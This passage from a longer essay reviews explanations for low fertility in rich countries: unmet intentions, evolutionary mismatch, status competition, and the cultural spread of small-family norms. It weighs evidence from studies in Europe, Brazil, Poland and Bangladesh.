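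The lack of a lasting relationship matters too. Lazzari and Beaujouan cite studies in which unmarried, divorced and separated people were less likely to have the children they wanted. *Heterogeneity in realization of short term fertility intentions across Europe*, by Spéder and Bálint, finds that people are more likely to carry out their short-term plans for children in European countries where jobs are stable, inflation is low and the welfare state is strong.

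No study has yet reliably measured how much of the gap is due to money, how much to partners and how much to infertility. Separating them may not be possible, because one cause often leads to another. A man with insecure work may find a partner late, and the couple may then have only a few years left to conceive. Giving him a secure job at 25 might have prevented the later problems, while paying for fertility treatment at 40 might not help.

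### How many births are missing?

If every woman had the number of children she intended, Austrian women born in the early 1970s would have averaged 1.95 children instead of 1.67, an increase of 17%. After three generations at the higher rate, 100 adults would have about 93 great-grandchildren, compared with about 58 at the lower rate. Italian women born in the late 1960s averaged 1.50 children. Another 0.6 would have been a 40% increase, to about 2.1, enough to replace their generation. Norwegian women, who intended to have 2.46 on average, would have been well above replacement.

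This calculation removes unplanned births as well as adding missing ones. Suppose ten women each intend to have two children, but five have one, four have two and one has four. They average 1.7. If all ten had exactly two, the average would be 2.0. If the five who fell short had a second child and the mother of four still had four, it would be 2.2. A policy that helped people have the children they wanted, without preventing unplanned births, could therefore raise fertility above the average intention.

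In many countries, the population would be roughly stable instead of shrinking if people had all the children they planned. But unmet plans explain much less of the gap between the number of children people have and the number they could raise. A modest estimate is that an ordinary couple in a rich country could raise four, close to the average of 3.8 in the Polish villages that Colleran and colleagues studied. Austrian women had 2.33 fewer than four, and their unmet intentions account for 12% of that shortfall. In Italy the figure is about a quarter. Even the British gap of 0.73 between ideal and achieved numbers would account for at most a little over a third.

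Most of the shortfall remains because people want about two children, a number that social norms help to set. Some face real obstacles to having two, but few are trying to have four.

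## Is low fertility a mismatch between old motives and new conditions?

Most people in rich countries want about two children. Their ancestors' motives usually led to many more births, and two centuries is too short for natural selection to have changed those motives much. Many evolutionary psychologists therefore see low fertility as an evolutionary mismatch. Biologists called such cases adaptive lag before "mismatch" came into use in the late 1980s, according to *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*.

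Other animals provide clearer cases. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes insects that lay their eggs on asphalt instead of on ponds. The insects look for a surface that reflects light as water does. That worked before people built roads, when nearly every such surface was water, but eggs laid on asphalt die.

A mismatch account of low human fertility needs the same parts: an old motive, a past condition in which it raised fitness, a change in that condition, and a path from the change to fewer births. It also has to show that people now have fewer children than would be best for their fitness. Suppose a mother could raise six children with her sisters' help but only three without it. If her sisters move away and she stops at three, her lower fertility is not a mismatch, because three is the most she can now raise. A mismatch might explain why she stopped at one.

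| Old motive | When it raised fitness | What changed | Path to fewer births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for sex | Sex usually led to births | Reliable contraception | Couples have sex without conceiving |
| Urge to prepare children for the conditions around them | Extra care kept more children alive | Nearly all children survive, and many compete for good jobs | Parents invest heavily in one or two |
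| Readiness for another baby when helpers are near | Relatives shared the work | Relatives live apart | Parents stop early |
| Desire for company and excitement | People found both in courtship and family life | Screens and other pastimes | Fewer couples form |
| Desire for status | Rank brought partners and food | Education and careers confer rank without limit | People postpone children to keep competing |

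### Birth control before the Pill

Births began to fall before good contraceptives arrived, which doesn't fit the idea that a desire for sex was enough to produce children until contraception separated the two. In France, births began to fall before 1800, and in Finland, family size fell by about two-fifths between the 1880s and the 1930s. The Uppsala cohort averaged 1.7 children and had already had most of them when the Pill went on sale in 1960. Colleran points out that withdrawal played a critical part in many fertility declines.

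People had also been limiting births for thousands of years. An Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1800 BC gives recipes for contraceptive pessaries. In much of West Africa, couples traditionally abstained from sex for many months after a birth, and in parts of eighteenth-century Japan parents often killed newborns they did not want to raise. Colleran thinks every population has probably tried to control its reproduction in some way. Yet before modern times women commonly had between 4.5 and 7 children, according to Our World in Data's *Fertility Rate* (2014). Withdrawal needs no equipment, so couples who wanted only two children could have had far fewer than six, but few couples seem to have wanted families that small.

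A trial in Burkina Faso, where women averaged 4.8 children in 2018, tested whether free contraception lowers birth rates when people still want large families. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 14,545 households in 500 villages. Married women in half the villages received vouchers for free family planning for three years, while those in the other half received a 10% discount. Free contraception did not lower birth rates, and the researchers could rule out even modest effects. *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, suggests this was because 92% of participants wanted more children, and many wanted six.

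The result might be quite different where people want two children and have no good way of stopping at two. Also, nearly a third of the women in the trial were already using modern contraception. Colleran notes that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users, which makes sense if they use contraception to space births.

Contraception therefore helps to explain how couples have few children without giving up sex, but not why they came to want few. A weaker claim is still plausible, that selection never made the desire for a fourth child strong because sex usually produced one anyway. Birth control is old enough for selection to have acted on this desire, but if parents mostly used it to delay a birth or avoid raising a child in a bad year, wanting many children would have made little difference to how many they raised.

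Versions of the mismatch explanation in which people came to want fewer children fit this history better. If parents began to care more about status or about investing in each child, they could have limited births with the methods they already had, and withdrawal was often enough.

### Safer children and crowded countries

*When parental care hurts* (2025) restates Kaplan's theory that parents now invest heavily in very few children because schooling pays and nearly every child survives. For this to be a mismatch, investing more in fewer children when deaths fell must once have increased reproductive success. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* offers some support, citing African surveys in which having many siblings made a larger relative difference to survival where fewer children died. But parents in farming populations rarely gained survivors by having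 fewer births, so those who responded to safer conditions by stopping at two would nearly always have had fewer surviving children.

The Burkina Faso trial also tested whether parents respond to news of falling child mortality. About half of the participants believed that their children were as likely to die as children in their mothers' generation, although the risk had fallen. The researchers told some participants about the decline, and birth rates did not change. J-PAL reports that people may not have believed the figures. An evolved response might also depend on how many children people see die, rather than on what they are told about mortality.

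Crowding might also be a cue. In a thinly populated place there is plenty for everyone, so people do best by starting early and having many children. In a crowded one, children need more skill to compete, so parents do better by starting later and investing more in each child. Rotella, Varnum and colleagues (2021) examined this idea in *Increasing population densities predict decreasing fertility rates over time*, using yearly figures for 174 countries from 1950 to 2019. After removing each country's trend over time, they found that higher density went with lower fertility in 116 countries, and the link was statistically significant in 98 of these. In 37 countries the link was significant in the opposite direction, about four times as many as expected by chance.

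A model that combined density with the passage of time accounted for 31% of the variation in fertility. As the researchers had predicted, the link between density and fertility was weaker in poor, unequal, violent and disease-ridden countries. They reasoned that preparing slowly for adult life is less beneficial where the future is dangerous.

Watling, in *Does higher density cause lower birth rates?*, rejects the study by Rotella and colleagues as evidence that crowding lowers fertility, and the main criticism is right. The study measured density as the number of people per square kilometre in a country. Borders rarely move, so a rise in density is a rise in population. During the demographic transition, populations grow while births fall, so density and fertility would move in opposite directions even if crowding had no effect on births.

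National population density is also a poor measure of how crowded people's lives are. Egypt has 113 people per square kilometre, less than half the British figure, but nearly all Egyptians live in places with more than 1,000, because most of the country is empty desert.

Watling adds that the researchers adjusted for many other factors without justifying their choice. They seem to have added these one at a time, which reduces the risk of fitting noise, but no single analysis then adjusts for income, schooling and contraception together. Removing a straight-line trend doesn't solve the problem either, because fertility typically falls steeply for a few decades and then levels off. The link's weakness in poor countries also has a simpler explanation, which is that populations grew while birth rates stayed high in places where the fertility decline had barely begun.

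Experiments are more promising. In one cited by Rotella and colleagues, people who learned that population density was rising said they wanted fewer children. This is evidence that thoughts of crowding can change what people say they want, though not that people have fewer children as a result. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* (2024), a study of 23 nations, finds that the link between density and reproduction differs by income and between men and women. Rotella told PsyPost that researchers still do not know the mechanism.

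### Help from relatives

Human mothers seldom raised children alone. Grandmothers, aunts and older siblings shared the work, and a mother with several helpers could have another baby sooner. Today many parents live far from their relatives, and older siblings are at school. Small families also leave the next generation with fewer aunts and uncles, so the shortage of helpers can get worse by itself.

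Having less help from relatives probably makes children harder to raise. But it is a mismatch only if parents respond by having fewer children than they could still manage. In that case, people with relatives nearby, or with enough money for a nanny, should have much larger families. In Britain, rich men have only slightly more children than poor men, although they can buy most of the help a grandmother would give.

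Relatives do not always encourage births, either. Colleran reports that their effects on fertility vary greatly and that relatives' interests often conflict. A grandmother who looks after one daughter's children has less time for another's, and she may want her daughter's wages more than a fifth grandchild. Relatives may matter more as a source of advice, which is relevant to how family norms spread.

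### Entertainment and online dating

The blog post *Fertility Roundup 3* mentions a "boredom theory" of fertility, on which people have fewer children because they have so many other ways to spend their time. People who wanted company or excitement used to have to find other people, and some of those meetings led to marriage, but now a phone is a fair substitute.

Dating apps may add to the problem. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes how they put a vast number of possible partners into one ranked pool. Women's interest concentrates on a few men, who have little reason to commit to anyone, and many of the other men give up. *Adaptive calibration in a world of human universals* (2026) cites an older experiment in which men rated their own partners as less attractive after seeing pictures of very attractive women. Dating apps can show a user hundreds of such faces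 in an evening, more than anyone saw in the past.

Such substitutes could well lower births by preventing couples from forming, since many people who have fewer children than they intended have none. But births fell for many decades before television, so entertainment can explain at most part of the recent decline. Evidence linking it to births is also scarce. Researchers could test for a link by comparing births in districts that got fast internet early with births in similar districts that got it late.

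### Status without a ceiling

Yong, Lim and Li (2023), in *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, set out the status version of the mismatch argument. They describe a past in which people lived in bands of up to about 150, shared meat and disliked boasting. Nobody could get very far ahead, and a moderate rank was enough to attract a partner and raise children. Farming then allowed people to accumulate wealth. Today a chief executive may earn 300 to 1,000 times as much as the company's workers, and people compare themselves with thousands of strangers. If people strive until they have caught up, they may now never stop, and the years they spend on degrees and promotions are also their most fertile years.

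Historical records support part of this account. Higher-ranking people in pre-industrial Finland had more grandchildren, but rank brought small families in Uppsala no additional descendants. Rank may have stopped leading to more descendants as schooling replaced land as the way to get ahead, a change that was under way in the Polish villages. But Finnish landowners mostly inherited their rank, so their many grandchildren do not show that *wanting* rank raised fitness.

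Lim, Li and colleagues, in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes* (2023), found that a stronger desire for status was associated with wanting fewer children, which predicted a preference for marrying and having a first child later. These findings concern attitudes rather than actual births. In PsyPost's *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later* (2023), the researchers say that future work must separate status competition from related factors.

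Economists have since modelled a similar process. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) extend earlier work on South Korea to more countries and assume that parents compare their children with other people's. In their model, each family's spending on education pushes others to spend more, which makes a third child more expensive for everyone. Tertilt and Wessel (2025) call this an educational arms race in *Are fertility rates falling because of social comparisons?*

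In Hill and Reeve's model, a family that stops competing risks having its line die out. Parents who stop competing in this newer model may lose only their standing relative to other families, so competing could lower their fitness, as a mismatch account requires. However, the economists assume the urge to compare and do not try to explain its origin.

### Does everyone in a rich country feel like an aristocrat?

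Yong and colleagues think that people judge their status relative to others. Someone who earns $30,000 where the average is $10,000 ranks higher than someone who earns $50,000 where the average is $70,000. If they are right, economic growth alone should not make people more concerned with status, because half the population is always below the median. To explain why people have become more concerned with it, Yong and colleagues have to rely on inequality and on people comparing themselves with a wider group.

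The economist Robin Hanson avoids this difficulty in his 2021 Overcoming Bias essay *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, which hypothesizes that people judge their relative status by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth did not differ much between societies for long, so anyone who lived in comfort year after year probably ranked high. Selection could therefore have produced a mind that judged rank by comfort.

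Industrial growth then made nearly everyone comfortable, and on this theory nearly everyone now behaves like an aristocrat. In the past, delaying children to compete for the highest positions could be worth the risk for aristocrats, because a woman who became queen might have many grandchildren. Hanson uses the same idea to explain longer lives, less violence, more schooling and wider interest in politics. This list is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these changes came as incomes rose, and almost any theory based on income would fit them.

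The theory doesn't fit fertility before the transition well. Well-off families typically had more children than poor ones, as the Finnish landowners did, but they should have had fewer if feeling rich led people to limit births. Present-day comparisons between countries also give the theory little support, since some countries much poorer than the United States now have lower fertility.

Lotteries provide a more direct test, because they make some people richer at random. *Fortunate Families* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) used data from three Swedish lotteries to compare players who had the same chance of winning a large prize. Over ten years, men had 0.056 more children for every million kronor they won (about $140,000), an increase of 13.6%. At that rate, one additional child would require a prize of about $2.5 million. Winning also made unmarried men about 30% more likely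 to marry within five years, and changes in marriage account for an estimated 20–40% of the effect on births. For women, the effect on fertility was small, positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If Hanson's theory is right, winners should feel they have risen in rank and so have fewer children, but the men who won had more. Hanson could reply that people judge their rank by their wealth over many years, perhaps including childhood, rather than by a single windfall. But ten years is a fairly long time to be rich without the expected effect appearing. The evidence against the theory is weaker for women, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall in fertility.

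An earlier theory that Hanson developed with Bill Dickens, described on Overcoming Bias, proposed that women in particular evolved to put more energy into status and less into children when they were personally richer. An objection published on Econlib was that men should then want more children than women do, especially in rich countries, but that both want about the same number.

The writer Richard Hanania saw another problem with the theory about aristocrats. Delaying children in the hope of becoming king increases reproductive success only if kings then have many children. Overcoming Bias' *Honing Fertility Fall Theories* quotes Hanania's objection that people would have to use absolute wealth to decide that they were aristocrats, then switch to signs of relative rank to decide whether they were kings. Hanson had accepted in a 2023 postscript that the theory needs a cue for being king,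 and suggested that it might be having people nearby who take one's orders. This would be easy to test, because managers with large staffs should then have unusually large families.

### Are these accounts fitted after the fact?

Hanania's complaint applies to mismatch accounts generally. Once researchers know that fertility has fallen, they can pick some feature of modern life, find an old motive it might have misdirected, and describe a past in which that motive worked. In a 2016 review, Colleran left adaptive lag out of the main discussion because hardly anyone had developed the theory. Without a model, it is hard to know how large a fall in fertility each account predicts, or when the fall should begin.

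Life history theory is the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and reproduction. Researchers have used it to make opposite predictions about how inequality affects fertility. Rotella and colleagues treat inequality as a sign of a harsh environment, which should lead people to have more children sooner. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* treats it as a source of status anxiety, which should lead people to have fewer children later. Either prediction might be correct in some settings, but researchers would have to specify those settings in advance.

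According to the 2026 paper, two opposite reactions to competition should also lower fertility. Some people strive harder and put off having children, while others decide they cannot win and give up on marriage. Both reactions probably occur. But if competition lowers births whether people strive harder or give up, low fertility in a competitive country is weak evidence for the theory.

The paper makes one prediction that could easily fail. Among people with the same income and housing, those who compare themselves with a wide and extreme set of people should want fewer children than those who compare themselves with their neighbours. Researchers have not yet tested this. They could randomly vary what people see on social media for several months and ask about family plans before and after, though counting births would take a much longer study.

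Of the versions considered here, status-seeking has the best support. It fits the Finnish and Swedish records, it does not depend on modern contraceptives, and economists have begun to model how it might work. It also fits with investment in children's education, because a child's success adds to the parents' status. But the desire for status cannot by itself explain why a degree confers more status than a fifth child. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* argues that explaining low fertility requires social norms and learning as well as evolved desires and trade-offs. A couple who want their neighbours' respect will have more children if the neighbours admire large families than if they admire careers.

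## How can a small-family norm spread if it lowers fitness?

People who prefer small families leave fewer children to inherit the preference. If children learned their views on family size only from their parents, a preference for two children would become rarer relative to a preference for six in every generation. But people also learn from teachers, neighbours, friends and television. Cultural transmission can be vertical (from parents), oblique (from other elders) or horizontal (among peers), so a small-family norm can spread if enough people adopt it from someone other than their parents to make up for the lower number of births.

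### Births and converts

Take a population of constant size, in which ordinary people leave one child each, or two per couple. People with a small-family habit leave *w* times as many, and their children keep the habit. While the habit is rare, each of these people also converts *b* children from other families. One small-family person then leaves *w* + *b* successors, so the habit spreads if

*w* + *b* > 1.

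If small-family people have half as many children as others, *w* is 0.5, and each must convert more than half a person on average. This is a low requirement for a teacher who sees hundreds of pupils. The requirement is higher in a growing population. If ordinary people leave two children each and small-family people leave one, each small-family person must convert more than one other person on average for small-family people to become a larger share of the population.

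To explain the demographic transition, the small-family habit also has to spread fast. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7, its share grows by a fifth each generation and would take more than 500 years to go from 1% of the population to half. To get there in three generations, each small-family person would have to convert more than three others. A rapid fall in births therefore needs either people with large audiences or some other change that makes many people reconsider family size at about the same time.

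*Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a fuller version of this model. A couple who both accept fertility control have a fraction *f* fewer children, and a couple in which only one partner accepts it have *f*/2 fewer. While the idea is rare, nearly everyone who accepts it has a partner who does not, so *w* = 1 − *f*/2. If couples who share the idea have half as many children, its first adopters have only a quarter fewer, and each needs to convert, on average, a little more than a quarter of a person for the idea to spread.

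The sum *w* + *b* applies when an older generation converts a younger one. If children convert one another instead, the condition is *w*(1 + *b*) > 1, because small-family parents have fewer children who can convert others. At *w* = 0.5, each of those children must convert more than one other child.

When most people have large families, conformity reduces *b* and makes it harder for the small-family habit to start spreading. Complete conformity stops it from spreading at all. Once more than half the population has adopted the habit, conformity speeds its spread. This could explain why birth rates sometimes barely respond to social change for decades and then fall suddenly.

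The model favours small families by assuming that people can learn to accept fertility control from anyone, but can learn the opposite view only from their parents. If admired people with large families also persuade others, *b* has to stand for the net gain, which could be negative.

### Where the first small families came from

Colleran suggests treating the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility as three separate problems, since each may have different causes. Transmission models are easiest to apply to spread, because people can copy the habit of having small families only once others have adopted it.

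Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, also proposed an origin for the small-family norm. Most people can become parents, but only a few can become managers, professors or politicians, and people who delay marriage and children have more time to compete for these positions. Those who get them become "cultural parents", whose values many others see and may adopt. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they argue that the beliefs that help people succeed in the professions will tend to spread, and that family size will fall as a result. They regard the Amish and Hutterites as exceptions because their customs block this process.

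Under this theory, successful people can spread small families without recommending them. A teacher with one child may give advice only about examinations, and pupils who follow it may also have just one child by 35. But the theory explains late births better than small families, since a woman who starts at 32 often still has time for three children. It also fits the nineteenth and twentieth centuries better than the eighteenth, when births began to fall in France although few people had a professional career to protect.

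Lesley Newson and colleagues instead propose that small-family norms spread when people have less contact with relatives. They suppose that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others, which makes sense in terms of inclusive fitness. In a village where most conversation is with relatives, even a weak bias can keep a high-fertility norm in place. When people move to towns, schools and offices, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm gradually weakens.

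The theory can explain a decline without assuming that admired people had small families first. However, *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* finds little support for it in studies of contraception. In Tanzania, women with relatives on their mother's side were more likely to use contraception, as were women with extended family ties in Thailand. In Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference. Contraception is an imperfect test, since many of these women may use it only to space births. Still, if relatives' encouragement to have children had a strong effect, these studies would probably show some sign of it.

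### How the habit spreads and lasts

Most cultural accounts of the norm's spread rely on prestige bias, the tendency to copy respected people, even in habits that did not contribute to their success. A few prominent people can influence thousands, so *b* can be large. Colleran notes that chance also matters more when many people copy a few.

Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built some of the first mathematical models of cultural change, emphasized that its speed depends on whom people learn from. Transmission from parents is slow, much like genetic inheritance, whereas one teacher can change a whole class. Feldman and Yasuo Ihara later modeled the effects of expanding schooling in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size* (2004). In their model, children inherit a taste for education from their parents. As this taste becomes more common, children learn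 more from teachers and other outsiders, among whom people with few children are overrepresented. Even a slight overrepresentation can make small families spread if education greatly increases how much children learn from outsiders.

Parents who send their children to school only for a good education may also expose them to a different view of family life. In Denton and colleagues' model, if small-family children convert others at a rate of 0.2 and there is no conformity, the small-family norm spreads only if couples who share it have more than two-thirds as many children as others. If universal schooling triples the rate of conversion, the norm can spread even if these couples have just over a quarter as many.

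Their model can also produce a delay between falling deaths and falling births. The researchers assume that education reduces mortality, so deaths start to fall as soon as schooling expands, while births fall only once schooling is common enough for the small-family idea to spread. In a related model, Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues link several communities and find that an idea established in an educated community can spread to less educated neighbours that would not have adopted it alone. This could plausibly explain why fertility decline often begins at lower levels of development in the regions it reaches later.

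Even once small families are normal, it is hard to explain how low fertility lasts. Suppose a rare minority has twice as many children as everyone else. Its share of the population grows unless more than half of its children adopt the majority's way of life. In a more detailed model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, which Colleran describes, large families eventually take over if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. In the model, low fertility lasts only if new ways of life keep drawing people away from what their parents did.

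### France and its neighbours

Fertility began to fall in France in the mid-eighteenth century, about a hundred years before the rest of Europe. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, call the French case completely at odds with classic theories, because the decline began well before modern economic growth and the fall in mortality. Prosperity, mass schooling and lower child mortality therefore cannot have started the French decline.

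The decline of religion may help explain why fertility fell early in parts of France. The Catholic Church condemned birth control, and its hold was weakening in those areas earlier than elsewhere. In research that Gobbi and colleagues summarize, the economists Tommy Murphy and Guillaume Blanc found that the most secular regions began their fertility decline up to a century before the most religious ones, and that their completed fertility was about one child lower. In terms of the transmission model, secularization could have removed a penalty for acting on a wish for fewer children that some couples already had, without making anyone else want fewer.

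Migrants then carried the habit from Paris to the rest of the country. To trace its spread abroad, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg measured how closely the languages of European regions were related. Births fell first in French-speaking regions, then in places with similar languages and cultures, and last in those whose languages were least related to French.

This pattern would be expected if people learned from those they could talk to, but the regions shared more than language. Napoleon's armies took French law to several neighbouring countries, and it required parents to divide their property equally among their children. Parents who wanted to keep a farm in one piece therefore had a reason to have fewer heirs. Gobbi and colleagues cite an estimate that equal division, adopted after the Revolution, reduced completed fertility in France by about half a child. The law came too late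 to have started the decline, but it may explain part of what looks like imitation.

Law and economy are less of a confound in the British case. In 1877, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant deliberately provoked a prosecution by publishing a book on birth control, and newspapers reported their trial widely. British births started to fall at about that time. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon report that births also started to fall then among people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa. These economies differed greatly, so they are unlikely to have reached the same turning point independently. However, the trial may have drawn so much attention because attitudes were already changing, so the timing does not show how much the trial itself mattered.

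### Soap operas and migrants

Television allows a better test, because broadcasters reach different places at different times for reasons that often have little to do with family size. The Globo network expanded across Brazil from the 1960s, and its evening soap operas mostly showed women with no children or only one. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared areas before and after the signal arrived. Women's yearly chance of giving birth fell by about 5%, and the effect was strongest among poorer women.

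The effect is modest relative to the total decline, since Brazil's fertility rate fell by more than half between 1960 and 1991. But the comparison probably understates television's influence, because viewers could pass on new ideas to people in places without a signal. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the stories from that of the other things television brought, including advertisements for things families might spend money on instead of children. In the United States, Kearney and Levine found that a reality show about teenage mothers reduced teenage births by 4.3%, but other economists have disputed that result.

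Migration separates culture from economic conditions in another way. American-born daughters of immigrants grow up with the same schools and labour market as other Americans, but their families come from countries with different norms. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found that these women had about 0.4 more children when fertility was higher in their ancestral country. Parents pass on wealth and religion as well as norms, but economic conditions in a country where these women never lived are unlikely to affect their births directly.

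In the 1970s, the Chinese government pressed the Han majority to have fewer children and exempted minorities from the birth quotas. Births still fell among minorities culturally close to the Han. This looks like imitation, though minority parents might also have had fewer children so they could spend more on each and compete with smaller Han families for school places and jobs.

Norms can also keep fertility up. Israel's total fertility rate is close to three, the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even though Israelis are well educated and housing there is expensive. Strictly Orthodox families explain part of this, but secular Jewish women also average about two children, more than women in nearly all other rich countries. Possible economic explanations include generous public funding of fertility treatment and help from grandparents, who seldom live far away in a small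 country. A cultural explanation is also plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence of a norm in favour of children is that people have them. Israel does at least show that wealth, schooling and contraceptives do not by themselves push fertility down to southern European levels.

### Educated neighbours in Poland

If people copy those around them, a woman's family size should depend on her neighbours as well as on her own circumstances. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, using their survey of women in rural Poland. The 22 communities lie close together, share a religion and an ethnicity, and have similar levels of economic development, which removes many of the usual differences between places.

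The researchers separated a woman's education relative to her community from the community's average education. An increase of one standard deviation in her relative education was associated with 13% fewer children, and the same increase in the community's average was associated with 18% fewer. The model predicts 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated, after adjusting for individual differences and for the community's wealth, population density and dependence on farming.

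Less educated women accounted for most of the contrast between communities. They had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university, but highly educated women's fertility was no lower in such places. If fiercer competition to educate children were the cause, we would expect highly educated women to respond at least as strongly as others. Family sizes also varied less in more educated communities, whether or not women's schooling varied less too.

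The researchers then asked the women about the people they knew. Women in better-educated communities did not have larger social networks, and their networks did not include fewer relatives or more people their own age, so the results do not support Newson's theory or the idea that peers were replacing parents. But their contacts were better educated, by 12% for each standard deviation increase in the community's average education. Nearly half of these contacts lived elsewhere, so neighbours' schooling seems to have been linked to whom women knew outside the village too.

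This is some of the best evidence for imitation, but it comes from one point in time and only 22 places. An educated village might also have better bus connections, more office jobs or higher expectations of parents, and any of these could make a third child less attractive to a woman even if she isn't imitating anyone. The researchers adjusted for several such differences but could not adjust for all of them. They also did not observe any woman changing her mind after meeting an educated neighbour.

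Another study of the same area, *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, found that older women who had used artificial contraceptives did not have significantly fewer children than those who had not. The women with smaller families were mainly those who had tracked their fertile days. Treating the spread of modern contraceptives as the spread of small families can therefore be misleading, because the desire for fewer children may spread differently from the methods used to limit births.

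### Three explanations compared in Bangladesh

Mary Shenk and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of economic and cultural explanations. They studied Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh where researchers had kept detailed population records since 1966, and where fertility had since fallen from 6.7 children per woman to 2.6. In 2010 they interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years.

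Haq reports for SciDev.Net that the team sorted 64 variables into three groups: mortality; the costs of children and the returns from investing in them; and the social transmission of small-family norms. The team then used statistical methods that score each explanation by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every extra variable. These methods can compare the explanations even where their predictions overlap.

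The economic explanation best fitted both the number of children born and the number who survived. According to *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most* (2013), a news report that reprints the study's abstract, women who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children. The researchers also found signs that the three kinds of cause reinforce one another.

This result deserves considerable weight because few other studies have tested all three explanations together with such detailed data. But it mainly explains why some women in Matlab had more children than others. Suppose that a new norm reduced every woman's family by three children, while differences in income led some women to have one more child than their neighbours. Comparing the women would reveal the effect of income but not that of the norm, even though the norm caused most of the decline.

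Colleran and colleagues note that studies of individuals within one population often favour economic explanations, while studies of neighbouring populations often favour cultural ones. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of comparison. To explain the decline itself, researchers need to follow many communities over time and measure both incomes and attitudes before births begin to fall.

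The importance of social transmission may also depend on the stage of the transition. *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* contrasts the Polish results with a study in Ethiopia, where women's education and the number of children they already had explained contraceptive uptake better than social transmission did. Copying successful people can spread small families only once successful people have them, so it probably matters less at the start of a decline. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* reports that, as of 2021, there was no direct causal evidence that prestige bias spreads low fertility at any stage.

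### Why the two kinds of cause are hard to separate

Schooling raises the pay a woman gives up by staying at home, but it also introduces her to teachers, books and classmates with different ideas about family life. A finding that educated women have fewer children therefore supports the economic and cultural explanations equally, and a study's conclusion can depend on whether researchers treat education as an economic or a cultural variable.

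The same problem affects prestige bias. A farmer's wife who sees that the doctor has two children, both at university, may decide to have two herself out of respect for the doctor, or because she concludes that two is the number she could afford to educate. The second reason is economic, with the doctor's family serving as information, but both reasons lead to the same number of children.

Gobbi and colleagues show how much economic and health measures leave unexplained. These measures do well at predicting which countries have high fertility, but badly at predicting where it has fallen most:

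| Measure | Share of variation in fertility between countries, 2010 | Share of variation in how much fertility changed, 1960–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Education (human capital) | 60% | 1% |
| Income per person | 61% | 7% |
| Child mortality | 78% | 6% |

Culture does not necessarily explain the rest. The second column compares changes over the same 50 years in countries at very different stages of the demographic transition. European countries grew much richer after 1960 but had only limited falls in fertility, at least partly because much of their decline had already happened. Each figure also covers only one measure and is based on a straight-line relationship, which the transition does not follow.

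Gobbi and colleagues propose that customs set upper and lower limits on family size, and that income and the cost of children affect it only between those limits. In parts of Africa where custom gives the family land to a single heir, parents can keep the land intact without limiting births, and women have about one more child than women in neighbouring ethnic groups. Where polygamy is common, co-wives may compete to have more children. When family size is at a customary limit, rising wages would have little effect until the custom changed. This helps to explain why economic growth lowers fertility in some places and not in others, though the limits in the published examples are illustrative rather than estimated.

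Cultural and economic causes are also hard to separate. An inheritance custom is part of a culture, but it works by changing what parents gain or lose from another child. South Korean parents likewise spend money on their children's education to keep up with other parents. In one economic model, South Korean fertility would be 28% higher if parents did not care how their children's education compared with that of others.

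### A misfiring motive or a second kind of selection?

If imitation caused much of the fertility decline, the argument that low fertility shows broken motives needs restating. The tendency to copy may itself be an evolved motive that now lowers reproductive success. Someone learning to hunt cannot easily tell whether the best hunter owes his success to his arrows, his diet or his prayers. Copying all three takes less effort than testing each, and the useless parts usually do little harm. Selection could favour copying even if it sometimes spread bad habits, as long as the benefits outweighed the harm on average.

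When high-ranking people still had larger families than others, copying them was unlikely to reduce fertility. Once success came to depend on long schooling and late marriage, copying successful people began to spread small families. On this account, low fertility is an evolutionary mismatch even though people want sex, babies and status as much as they did before.

The other possibility is to treat culture as a second process of selection. Habits vary, people pass them on, and some spread to more people than others, so habits have a kind of fitness of their own. In the simple model this fitness is *w* + *b*, and only *w* depends on births. A celibate priesthood, the extreme case, has a *w* of zero but can last for centuries by recruiting other people's children. Selection among habits produces small families for the same reason, whether or not they benefit anyone's genes.

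The two accounts are compatible, because cultural selection among habits requires people who are inclined to copy them. But they emphasize different causes. The first implies that researchers should study what evolved minds treat as a sign of success. Under the second, a couple's motives may be working much as they always did, and the explanation lies in which habits people happened to copy.

Colleran also raises the possibility that low fertility harms individuals' fitness but helps their group. Countries where births fall have more workers per child for a few decades, which can make them richer, and other countries may then copy their institutions or lose migrants to them. This is still a hypothesis, and to support it researchers would have to show that such gains outweigh the births the group forgoes. A country whose population falls by a third each generation will find it hard to stay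 ahead for long.

### Hanson's cultural drift

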